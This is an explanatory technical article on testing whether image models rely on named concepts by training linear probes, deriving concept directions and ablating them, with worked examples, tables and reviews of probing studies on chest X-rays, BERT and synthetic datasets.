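# Testing whether a vision model relies on a concept, with linear probes and ablation

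## What the procedure tests and where it came from

Probing with ablation tests whether a neural network that processes images relies on a given property of those images, called the *concept*. A concept can be anything a person can name and label in images, such as "lane markings present" or "patient is over 60". An auditor may want to know whether a driving model's steering depends on painted lane markings, or whether a diagnostic model's output depends on the patient's sex. Accuracy on a test set cannot answer these questions, because two models can reach the same accuracy using different cues. The procedure instead locates the concept in the numbers inside the network, removes it, and compares the model's output before and after.

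### Activations, tokens and directions

An image model is a sequence of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives from the layer before. A layer's *activation* is the vector of numbers it outputs for a particular image. When an auditor picks one layer to study, that choice divides the model in two. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses this division, with an encoder that turns the image into an activation h and a head that turns h into the output.

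The form of h depends on the architecture. A convolutional network produces a grid with several numbers, or channels, at each position. Researchers either flatten the grid into one long vector or average over the positions. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch by its own vector, a *token*. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 tokens. The layers mix information between tokens, so a patch's token deep in the network also carries information about its surroundings. Many vision transformers add a class token, which belongs to no patch and gathers information about the whole image. An auditor can probe the class token, the average of the patch tokens, or individual patch tokens. The choice matters for a concept like lane markings, which fill only a small part of the image.

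A classifier's final layer gives a reason to expect a concept to correspond to a direction. For each class, it computes a weighted sum w·h + b, where h is the last activation, so the class's score depends only on h's position along w. Training therefore pushes the classes apart along straight lines in the last activation. It doesn't directly push earlier layers to do this, and *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) describes any linear separability there as a by-product.

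The linear representation hypothesis is the broader claim that networks represent features in general as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong form, which covers all features, from a weak form, which covers some. The strong form has counterexamples, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week. There is plenty of evidence for the weak form, but Lee and colleagues point out that evidence for one feature in one model does not carry over to another feature or model.

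Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) examined 46 image encoders in *Do vision models know that three is three?*. They paired images that differed in one concept and were otherwise as similar as they could find, subtracted one activation from the other, and checked whether the differences pointed the same way. The differences nearly always did within one kind of image, such as hand gestures or handwritten digits. For the step from two to three, every encoder showed a consistent direction within every kind of image tested. But a direction estimated on one kind of image carried over to another in only 46.9% of comparisons, and in 18.3% for the step from dry to wet. A direction learned from one kind of image may therefore miss the same concept in another. Sonthalia and colleagues also warn that a linear classifier can separate two groups of activations even when no single direction describes the change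 from one to the other.

### Encoded and relied on

A concept is *encoded* in a layer if a classifier can read it from the activations. The model *relies* on the concept if its output changes when that information is removed. Encoding and reliance can differ greatly, for example in models trained on chest X-rays.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, passed X-rays from 60,518 patients through six pretrained image models. Linear classifiers trained on the activations recognised the patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.942. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then subtracted the part of each activation that sex could linearly predict, and trained classifiers for ten findings, such as pneumonia, on what remained.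 On average, the AUROC for those findings fell by less than 0.001. Classifiers recognised heart failure less well, with an AUROC of 0.774, but removing it lowered the AUROC for the findings by 0.018, the largest drop for any of the 24 patient attributes.

The researchers trained new diagnostic classifiers after removing the linear signal for sex, so their result for sex shows how well classifiers can diagnose without that signal, not what an existing classifier does with it. They also removed only the linear signal, and a small neural network could still recover sex from the altered activations with an AUROC of 0.97.

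A network can carry information it doesn't use, as Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) illustrate with a toy case in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. Suppose a model sorts objects by colour using two features, and shape depends on the same two features with different weights. A new classifier can then read shape perfectly from the model's features, although shape is irrelevant to colour. In practice, they found that a new final layer on top of a network trained only on everyday photographs could recognise sex from chest X-rays with an AUC above 0.90. General-purpose visual features apparently contain a lot of information that nobody trained them to capture. Glocker and colleagues conclude that being able to read a concept from a model's features is necessary but not sufficient to show that the model uses it.

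### The procedure in four steps

1. **Train a probe.** The auditor collects images with and without the concept, runs them through the frozen model, and fits a linear classifier to the activations: p = σ(w·h + b), where σ squashes the score into a probability between 0 and 1. Good accuracy on fresh images shows that the layer encodes the concept in linear form. Poor accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, since later layers may extract the concept by nonlinear means.

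2. **Take its direction.** The weights of the probe, scaled to length one, give v = w/‖w‖. This is the *concept direction*, also known as a concept activation vector or CAV. It is a guess about where the concept sits. If most of the example images with lane markings also show a motorway, v may point partly towards motorways.

3. **Ablate it.** The simplest ablation subtracts the component of the activation along v: h′ = h − (h·v)v. All images now have the same value, zero, along v, and the original probe returns the same answer for each of them. That disables one probe, and the concept may survive elsewhere in the activation. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, working with sequence models, trained new probes after ablations of this kind and found that they regained the original accuracy in every case checked.

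4. **Measure the output.** The auditor feeds h′ to the rest of the model and compares the result with the output for h. A change larger than random directions produce is evidence that the output depends on something the ablation removed, which may be the concept or a correlate of it. An unchanged output counts against reliance only if the concept's information has really gone.

This procedure tests a chosen concept over a whole set of images, whereas a saliency map scores the pixels of one image at a time and does not let the user choose the concept. Editing the image tests the entire model from the input onwards, but it requires an image in which only the concept has changed, which is hard to make for a patient's sex in an X-ray. Ablation needs no new image, but it depends on how well v captures the concept.

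### From thermometers to amnesia

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes to monitor image classifiers. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. Each probe has its own trainable weights, and none influences the model. Their main experiments measured how well probes could predict the model's own target classes from each layer. In ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, the probes' error on the photo collection ImageNet fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block.

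Readability rises with depth because the format of the information improves. The amount of information cannot increase, since a layer can only pass on or lose what the image contained. A linear probe measures how easily a simple classifier can extract a concept, and how this changes with depth varies by concept. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, found that probes for snakes improved all the way through a smaller ResNet, while probes for a texture pattern did best at intermediate layers.

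Alain and Bengio noted that probes could use labels other than the model's own, which lets them test for any chosen factor. They also found early evidence that a probe's accuracy may mean little. In a small network for handwritten digits, passing the images through the layers reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2% while the weights were still random.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced TCAV in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The user defines a concept with example pictures, about 30 in some experiments, and supplies a set of random pictures for comparison. A linear classifier separates the two sets, and the vector perpendicular to its boundary is the concept activation vector (CAV). TCAV then estimates whether a small change in the direction of the CAV would raise the score for a class, such as whether "striped" raises the score for "zebra". This connects the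 concept to the model's output without retraining the model. However, TCAV measures sensitivity to slightly more of the concept and does not directly measure how the model would perform without it.

The removal step came from research on language. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, reasoned that if a model uses a property for a task, removing the property should hurt its performance. They studied BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They erased grammatical properties from BERT's final activations with iterative nullspace projection, which trains one probe after another and deletes the directions each one finds. They continued until linear probes did no better than guessing the most common label, then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

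| Property erased | Probe accuracy (commonest label), % | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after erasure, % | Word accuracy after random deletion, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
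| Start of phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Word accuracy was about 94% before any deletion. Coarse part of speech showed the clearest evidence of reliance. Erasing it lowered word accuracy by 32 points, while the random control lowered it by fewer than five. Probes detected phrase boundaries well, but erasing them did not lower word accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the drop in word accuracy after erasure.

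The row for dependency relations, which describe how words attach to one another in a sentence, deserves more caution than Elazar and colleagues gave it. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so deleting 738 leaves only 30, and deleting as many at random was almost as destructive. The finding on phrase boundaries is also narrower than it first appears, because it comes from inputs in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, erasing the ends of phrases lowered prediction accuracy by about 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions. They also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but no longer use them in the last. A finding that BERT does not rely on a concept therefore applies only to the layer and kind of input tested.

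### Unit tests for image encoders

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, combined probing and ablation on image encoders. They wanted to know whether neural networks have concepts in the sense used by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, as building blocks that combine into larger concepts and cause behaviour. They drew simple synthetic images in which the right answer was known by construction. Each image had one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and a clean or fuzzy outline. The combinations make 18 classes, each with a nonsense name such as "dax" or "blick" and 1,000 training images.

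Lovering and Pavlick tested five encoders. Three were pretrained: a ResNet trained on ImageNet, and a ResNet and a vision transformer from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. The other two, a ResNet and a small convolutional network, were trained only on the synthetic images. Linear classifiers predicted the class from the encoder's output, and linear probes detected layout, shape and outline. For the ablation, Lovering and Pavlick used iterative nullspace projection but reported only the results after its first round.

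The first test changed the images. When two images differed in a single attribute, the classifiers gave the right names about 98% of the time. In a harder version, 99% of the training images in each class shared a colour. The pretrained encoders still reached 75% accuracy on images where colour no longer indicated the class, while chance was 5.6%.

The second test measured how well the probes recognised attributes in classes they had not been trained on. Probes trained on each attribute in only one class scored around 75%, and more varied training raised the score. The third test applied the ablation and tested the probes again. Their accuracy mostly fell to about chance on the ablated attribute, while they kept working on the other two, which suggests that the encoders store the three attributes fairly separately.

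Only the fourth test bears on reliance. After layout is ablated, for example, the classifier should confuse classes that differ only in layout but still tell ovals from rectangles. All five encoders failed this test because accuracy on the ablated attribute stayed far above chance. Further rounds of deletion lowered that accuracy, but they also lowered accuracy on the other attributes.

Lovering and Pavlick offer two explanations. The encoder may represent "horizontal oval" as a separate unit, alongside "horizontal" and "oval", and the classifier may use only the combined unit. Alternatively, the ablation may have been inadequate. Either way, the activations must still have carried layout information, because the classifier could not have kept getting the layout right without it. The failed test is therefore poor evidence that the classifiers don't use layout. It shows that a probe can stop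 detecting a concept while the classifier still uses the same information in another form.

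## Choosing the examples and training the probe

A probe learns a concept only from the images an auditor supplies, some that show the concept (positives) and some that do not (negatives). If the positives for lane markings show motorways and the negatives show country lanes, the probe can score well by detecting crash barriers instead.

### Positives, negatives and confounds

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how far probes depend on such cues. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 148 kinds of object, including horses, cars and buildings. For each object they trained a probe on 50 positives and 50 negatives, then trained a second probe using the first one's false positives as its positives. The second probes were trained without any images of their object, yet they averaged 74% accuracy at detecting it, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes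 and 50% for guessing. Some of the false positives may have shown similar objects, such as cows for the horse probe, so the 74% does not measure the influence of background alone.

The choice of negative examples affects both a probe's accuracy and what it detects. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, probed a ResNet-50 that detects melanoma for clinical concepts such as "irregular vascular structures", with 70 images per concept. The probes reached only 50–65% accuracy when the negatives were random skin images, and 60–75% when the negatives were images that experts had marked as lacking the feature altogether. But the expert-marked negatives also changed what the probes detected. The directions for regular and irregular vascular structures were more similar to each other than to those for most other concepts, although they should point apart. This is probably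 because both probes had learned to detect vascular structures of any kind. To isolate irregularity, an auditor would need to use images of regular structures as the negatives.

Auditors can balance confounds, for example by including motorways and country lanes in the same proportions among images with markings and images without. Paired images that differ only in the concept control for more, because nothing the two images share can help the probe tell them apart. Auditors can render such pairs in a simulator or edit photographs, as some do for driving scenes. Editing can leave traces that the probe detects instead of the concept, so editing both images of a pair is safer. Generated negatives also need checking. In *From Activation to Specificity* (2026), a brain-imaging study, the language and vision models that produced the negatives often failed to exclude broad properties such as sky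 and reflection.

Correlated concepts can create a false impression of reliance, a problem Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. They built Elements, a synthetic dataset of images with four coloured, textured shapes, and trained networks on three versions of it. Colour and shape were independent in the first version, only triangles could be red in the second, and red and triangle always occurred together in the third. The directions for "red" and "triangle" grew more alike with each version. In the second version, TCAV indicated that redness raised the score for "striped triangles", although colour isn't part of that class's definition.

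Nicolson and colleagues consider this result misleading because the network made no errors on the 2,374 test images containing striped triangles. But every red object in that version was a triangle, so the network could have used redness as extra evidence without making a mistake. Every red object in the example images for "red" was also a triangle, which makes it hard to tell whether the association came from the network or from the examples.

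### The collection the images come from

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how the choice of example images affects a probe when the model and the concept stay the same. They used a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and trained probes for 32 concepts on two public collections, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). The probes worked well on both, with average AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.88. But the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Two random directions in the probed layer, which has 512 dimensions, typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero. Subtracting one of a concept's two directions from the model's activations would therefore barely change the activations along the other.

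Dogs appear in 12% of images in the Pascal collection and 0.5% of those in ADE20k, and Pascal's bedroom images tend to be close views of a person or animal on a bed. Explanations built from the two collections also differed. One method linked the scene "hockey arena" to grandstands, goals and ice rinks when it used ADE20k, and to playthings and roads when it used Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing example images that resemble the model's training data.

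The auditor then divides the images into a training set for fitting the probe, a validation set for choosing its settings, and a test set for measuring its final accuracy. All images of one patient, or all frames of one drive, must go into the same set. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so if a drive appears in both the training and test sets, the probe can predict a test frame's label by identifying the drive.

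### Fitting the probe

For a concept that is either present or absent, the standard probe is logistic regression. Let hᵢ be the activation for image i, and let yᵢ be 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. The probe's output is pᵢ = σ(w·hᵢ + b), and training chooses w and b to minimise

L(w, b) = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖².

The first part of the loss grows when the probe assigns a low probability to a positive example or a high probability to a negative one. The second part penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

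The penalty matters because activations often have far more dimensions than the auditor has images. A flat boundary can then separate the training images perfectly, as Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found for all 148 of their concepts. Without a penalty, scaling up a w that separates the images always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit, in a direction that depends on the optimisation algorithm. A penalty with λ above zero yields a single best w. The alternative penalty λ Σⱼ|wⱼ| sets many weights to exactly zero, which suits a concept that occupies few channels. Ramaswamy and colleagues tried several values of λ and kept the one with the best AUROC on the validation images.

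Auditors usually rescale each dimension to the same spread before fitting, since the penalty would otherwise favour dimensions with large values. They must then divide each weight by its dimension's original standard deviation to express w in the model's original units. Even after this conversion, w can be a noisy estimate of the concept's direction.

For a continuous concept such as age, a cut-off like "over 60" throws away the difference between 61 and 90. A regression probe keeps it by minimising

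(1/n) Σᵢ (w·hᵢ + b − yᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²,

where yᵢ is now the patient's age. The solution has an exact formula, which makes this probe quick to fit. To judge it, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) compares its error with that of probes trained on shuffled labels. The score is 1 − (probe error / shuffled error), so 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than shuffled labels.

### Which activations to use

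The last layer is not always the best one to probe, although probe accuracy often rises with depth. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, ran nearly 90,000 probes on 15 vision transformers and 18 image-classification datasets. Each transformer layer contains several modules and adds their results to a running vector, the *residual stream*, which it passes on. Standard practice is to probe this stream after the last layer. Choosing the best layer and module instead raised accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. In 64.8% of the 270 model-dataset pairs, the best place to probe was the intermediate output inside a layer's feedforward module, usually in the second half of the network.

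That result identifies where a classifier can detect a concept most accurately, which may not be the best place to ablate it. The residual stream carries information around each feedforward module, so removing a concept inside the module can leave it intact in the stream. An auditor testing reliance therefore has good reason to probe the stream between layers, even if the probe is somewhat less accurate there.

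The choice of layer can also change the conclusion. Nicolson and colleagues asked whether a concept direction v₁ in one layer could be equivalent to a direction v₂ in a later one. This requires f(h₁ + v₁) = h₂ + v₂ for every image, where h₁ and h₂ are the image's activations in the two layers and f is the part of the network between them. They proved that this holds only if f is linear apart from a component that repeats exactly with period v₁, which a trained network is unlikely to satisfy. In a ResNet-50, even directions that they optimised to match did not match exactly.

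TCAV results therefore varied between layers. Probes for "striped" were more than 96% accurate in every layer tested, but only the last layer's result indicated that stripes raised the scores for tigers and leopards. For 14% of the 96 concept-class pairs in that network, results from at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the rest. The figure was 23% for a small network trained on Elements. Nicolson and colleagues recommend probing several layers.

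#### Pooled or patch by patch

Averaging the patch tokens gives one activation per image, so the auditor needs only one label per image. Since w·(average of hᵢ) equals the average of w·hᵢ, the pooled score is the mean of the patch scores. If lane markings fill 10 of 196 patches, averaging reduces their signal to about 5% of its strength in a single patch. A per-patch probe avoids this dilution but needs a label for each patch, which the auditor can derive from an outline of the markings. *SpaRRTa* (2026) describes a compromise in which the probe learns how much to weight each patch before averaging.

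The best tokens to probe differ between models. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing*, found that in DINOv2, a widely used image encoder, the class token carried most of the information their probes could use. In MAE, an encoder trained to fill in missing patches, the probes gained more from the patch tokens. For a reliance test, the auditor should also consider which tokens the rest of the model uses, because a probe on the average of the patch tokens gives little information about a concept that reaches the output through the class token.

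In convolutional networks, flattening the grid gives every position its own weights, and the probe may learn where the concept usually appears. Nicolson and colleagues computed the length of the weight vector at each position. When all the examples had the concept on the right, the weights on the left were close to zero. They then trained a network on classes such as "striped triangles on the left". This class responded to a direction for stripes on the left, but its response to a direction for stripes on the right was often no stronger than its response to random directions. Their preliminary evidence suggests the same problem in vision transformers. Lane markings almost always lie in the lower half of a driving image, so a flattened probe would learn "markings in the lower half".

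### Judging the probe's accuracy

Auditors first compare a probe's accuracy with the base rate. If 90% of road images have lane markings, a probe that always outputs "yes" is 90% accurate. Auditors therefore report AUROC, or test on equal numbers of images with and without the concept.

A probe on the raw pixels shows how well a linear classifier can detect the concept without the network, and a probe on the same network with random weights shows how much of the accuracy comes from the architecture. The random-weights baseline is worth running because random layers improved the probes in Alain and Bengio's digit experiment. If either baseline matches the trained network, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that training made the concept easier to read, though the model might still use the concept.

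A *control task* measures how much a probe can achieve by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed it for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to recognise parts of speech in the activations of ELMo. For the control, they gave every word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can get these labels right only by recognising the word and memorising its label. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones.

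| Activations | Linear probe: accuracy, % | Linear probe: selectivity | Small neural network: accuracy, % | Small neural network: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained upper layers | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

On layer 1, the linear probe and the neural network had almost the same accuracy on the real labels, but the neural network got 92.8% of the random labels right and the linear probe 71.2%. This is a strong argument for linear probes. Selectivity, the difference between accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones, also separated the trained second layer from the untrained one, which accuracy alone barely did.

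One control for X-rays would be to give each patient a random label, use it for all of that patient's images, and train a probe to predict it. No probe should beat chance on the test patients if each patient's images are all in the same set. When images are split at random instead, the control's accuracy shows how much a probe could gain by recognising patients.

A different control suits data from several hospitals. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, shuffles the real labels only among activations from the same position in a chain of reasoning. Shuffling patients' sex within each hospital would leave each hospital's share of women unchanged. If a probe trained on the shuffled labels still predicts sex, it is using which hospital each patient came from.

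Control tasks can be misleading. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that prompts the model scored 74.48% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective method, but another test in the same paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. A high control score may not be due to the probe, because activations that identify each word also make labels attached to words easier to learn.

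If accuracy stays high through these checks, the activations contain something linearly readable that correlates with the concept. It may still be a confound, as the horse probes trained without horses show. Low accuracy can result from too few examples, unsuitable negatives, the wrong layer, dilution by pooling, or nonlinear encoding.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that concepts were often harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. The median precision score, adjusted for how common each label is, was 7.6% for concepts in Broden, a collection that includes ADE20k and Pascal, and 37.5% for the scene classes. For a set of bird images, it was 2.3% for concepts such as plumage features and 65.9% for species. They conclude that if "bathroom" is easier to learn from a network's features than "toilet", it is doubtful that the network recognises bathrooms by their toilets.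 The comparison is somewhat uneven, however, because some concept probes were trained on little more than ten positive images.

### Tampered examples

Because a probe may depend on a few dozen images, anyone who alters them can influence the audit. Brown and Kvinge (2023), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, showed that subtle changes to the example images can hide a real association or create a false one, without any change to the model. The altered images made TCAV rate "scaly" as much less important for snakes, and "corgi" as important for recognising honeycombs. Images altered using one network also distorted the results for others, including a vision transformer.

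Random noise in the examples also shifted the results, so results can be misleading even without an attacker. Brown and Kvinge did not test ablation, but ablation starts from the same kind of probe. An auditor can reduce the risk by collecting the examples independently of the model's developer and repeating the analysis with a second set from another source.

### Finding concepts to test

All of this assumes the auditor knows which concept to test. Several methods from 2026 propose candidates. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) start from the 20,000 most common English words plus medical terms. They use a CLIP model to score how well each word matches each image, then train a regression probe to predict those scores from the audited model's activations. Finally, they rank the words by how strongly a small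 step along each word's probe direction changes the model's output.

They checked the ranking on synthetic images, where they could measure each feature's true effect by changing it. The scores tracked the true effects for six of eight pairs of features, but not for the two pairs that described position in the image (top or bottom, and left or right). In a harder test, a feature that counted against a label in training was correlated with that label in the audit images. The method identified the direction of the feature's effect in 92% of cases, compared with 18% for a method based only on correlations between images and outputs.

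*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no list of words. The researchers break the activations of image patches into a small number of recurring components, then look at images the model got wrong. For each image, they compute the change in activation that would move the model towards the right answer, and flag the components that this change adds or removes. If the model fails to recognise a waterbird photographed on land, for example, the change may add water, since the bird is already there. On Waterbirds, a benchmark in which background predicts the type of bird, the flagged components had an average correlation of 0.39 with the background, against 0.15 for the others. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which gender predicts hair colour, the correlations with gender were only 0.16 and 0.12. The method may therefore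 miss the kind of attribute a demographic audit examines.

Some proposals are specific enough to act on. *S²COPE* (2026) produced descriptions such as "orange circular marker" for a set of skin images in which coloured calibration stickers accompany benign lesions, without being told about the stickers. Adding a sticker made the classifier misjudge 74.9% of the malignant lesions it had previously got right. After the researchers filtered out images with such markers and retrained the classifier, the figure was 59.9%. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) traces links between concepts inside a vision transformer, such as graffiti with freight cars and bird feeders with hummingbirds. It also separates concepts that merely accompany a class from those the model relies on.

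A search through thousands of candidate concepts will find some that pass a significance test by chance, so Janizek and colleagues divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of concepts, which gives 0.0000025 for 20,000. Their labels also carry over any errors in how CLIP associates words with images. A concept that passes still needs its own positive and negative examples, taken from images not used in the search.

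## Turning the probe into a concept direction

The simplest way to get a concept direction is to scale the probe's weight vector to length one. But the probe is trained to separate positives from negatives, while ablation requires the direction in which the activation moves when only the concept changes. These directions differ when another signal overlaps with the concept, because the weights that best separate the examples also cancel that signal.

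### A worked example in two dimensions

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, illustrate the problem with data that have only two dimensions. In a version for a concept that is either present or absent, the activation is

h = c(1, 0) + d(1, 1),

where c is 1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent. The second signal, d, is a *distractor*, which varies around zero independently of c. For a driving model, c might stand for lane markings and d for the brightness of the scene.

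The first coordinate of h is c + d and the second is d. Subtracting the second from the first leaves c, so the separating weights are w = (1, −1). In general, weights (a, b) give the score ac + (a + b)d, so the distractor d drops out only if b = −a. The second coordinate contains no information about the concept, and its weight of −1 only cancels d.

The average activation is (1, 0) for the positives and (−1, 0) for the negatives, so the difference between the class means is (2, 0). The concept moves the activation in this direction, which is at 45 degrees to the separating weights.

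To ablate along the weights, the auditor scales them to v = (1, −1)/√2. The component h·v is c/√2, and subtracting (h·v)v = (c/2)(1, −1) gives

h′ = (c + d − c/2, d + c/2) = (c/2 + d)(1, 1).

The original probe now gives every image a score of zero, but both coordinates equal c/2 + d, so a new probe can still partly detect the concept. If d is normally distributed, the new probe is right 69% of the time when the standard deviation of d is 1, and 98% of the time when it is 0.25. Ablating along (1, 0) instead gives h′ = (0, d), which doesn't contain c.

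Ablating along the weights can also give a false negative or a false positive for reliance. If the rest of the model adds the two coordinates, its output is c + 2d, which depends on the concept. Ablating along (1, −1) leaves this sum unchanged, so the test misses the reliance. If the rest of the model uses only the second coordinate, its output is d, which doesn't depend on the concept. The same ablation changes this output to c/2 + d, which falsely suggests reliance. Ablating along (1, 0) correctly changes the output in the first case and leaves it unchanged in the second. The change in the first case is somewhat too large, though, because the ablation also deletes the d in the first coordinate.

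Kindermans and colleagues found signs of the same problem in VGG16, an older convolutional network. For individual neurons, a direction learned from the data captured more of the relevant signal than the neuron's own weights did.

### Weights, means and patterns

Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the mean activations of the positives and negatives, and let Σ be the covariance matrix within each class, which describes how the dimensions vary together among images with the same label. If both classes are normally distributed with the same Σ, the best separating weights are

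w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

This is Fisher's linear discriminant. The factor Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions in which activations vary for reasons other than the concept. If the distractor d in the example has variance s² and each coordinate has independent noise of variance ε², the weights are proportional to (s² + ε², −s²). Their direction is close to (1, −1) when s² is much larger than ε², and close to (1, 0) when it is much smaller. The weights point in the same direction as the difference between class means if activations vary equally in all directions, which is rare in real layers.

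Other linear classifiers behave similarly. Ridge regression, the penalized least-squares method behind the probe for age, has the solution

w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀt,

where H contains the activations, one row per image, t contains the labels, and both are centred on zero. A large λ makes the matrix in brackets almost a multiple of the identity matrix I, and w then approaches the difference of means, as Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show in *Concept Activation Vectors*. The penalty therefore also rotates the direction, and the λ that gives the most accurate probe need not give the best direction.

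The *pattern-based CAV* reverses the regression. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, adapted it from methods for interpreting brain scans. Instead of predicting the label from the activation, it predicts each dimension of the activation from the label, h ≈ tv + b. The least-squares solution is

v = cov(h, t)/var(t) = Σᵢ(hᵢ − h̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / Σᵢ(tᵢ − t̄)²,

where Σᵢ denotes a sum over images and a bar denotes an average. If the labels are 0 and 1, v is exactly μ₊ − μ₋. Ablating along it leaves both classes with the same mean, which is the condition for linear erasure.

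*FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) uses the vector from the mean of all the examples to the mean of the positives. This vector is shorter than the difference between the class means but points in the same direction, so scaling both to length one gives the same CAV. Computing it was on average 46 times faster than training a support vector machine (SVM), the original TCAV's classifier, which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. It was also faster and more accurate than the full Fisher formula in the paper's tests, which used 60 positives and 60 random images per concept. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 has 100,352 dimensions when flattened, far too many for 120 images to give a usable estimate of Σ.

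The difference of means can also pick up other features that correlate with the concept. Suppose scenes with lane markings tend to be brighter, so that d averages 0.5 among the positives and −0.5 among the negatives. The separating weights are still (1, −1), but the class means now differ along (3, 1). Ablating that direction removes some brightness as well as the markings, and losing either one could change the output. Balanced examples therefore matter even more for the difference of means than for the probe's accuracy.

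### Tests against known directions

Pahde and colleagues tested both kinds of direction on images in which they could add or remove the concept themselves. They used three datasets:

- **Skin lesions (ISIC2019):** 25,331 photographs, with a timestamp added to 1% of the melanoma images.
- **Hand X-rays (Pediatric Bone Age):** 12,611 images in five age groups, with 20% of the images in one group made brighter.
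- **FunnyBirds:** computer-generated birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape. All other parts were random, so the networks had to use the defining part.

The networks included VGG16, several ResNets and EfficientNets, and vision transformers. For each image, the researchers subtracted the activation without the concept from the activation with it and treated the difference as the true direction. They then averaged the cosine similarity between the estimated direction and these true directions.

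The pattern-based CAV was significantly closer to the true direction than the weights of an SVM in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets. The SVM was better at separating images with the concept from images without it. Most of the classifiers trained on FunnyBirds were more than 90% accurate on new images, so an accurate probe can still give a poor direction. Pattern-based CAVs were also less affected when the researchers used fewer examples or mislabelled some of them. Random mislabelling brings the two class means closer together but does not, on average, change the direction between them.

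This measure of alignment somewhat favours the pattern-based CAV. The researchers added the timestamps and brightness themselves, so few other differences between positives and negatives could distort the class means. The advantage could be smaller in an audit with confounded examples.

A second experiment tested whether the directions could help change a model. The researchers briefly retrained each network with a penalty on how strongly its output responded to small steps along the estimated direction. If the direction is right, the network should stop using the timestamp as a sign of melanoma. The table shows accuracy on skin images after the researchers added a timestamp to each one. The middle column gives the best result from four kinds of linear classifier.

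| Network | No correction, % | Best classifier direction, % | Pattern-based direction, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 28 | 37 | 69 |
| ResNet-50 | 51 | 69 | 71 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55 | 67 | 72 |
| Vision transformer | 67 | 72 | 73 |

The gain is large for VGG16 but within the margin of error for ResNet-50 and the vision transformer. Real adhesive bandages in the skin images had little effect on most of the networks' accuracy before correction, so correcting for them changed little whichever direction the researchers used.

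The choice of direction also affected TCAV scores. On FunnyBirds, where every class depends on its defining part, pattern-based CAVs gave the strongest possible score for VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, while classifier weights understated the dependence. For ResNet-18, all methods gave the strongest score. Pahde and colleagues still recommend classifier weights for detecting whether an image shows a concept. An auditor can therefore use the probe to test whether a layer encodes the concept, and the difference of means to ablate it.

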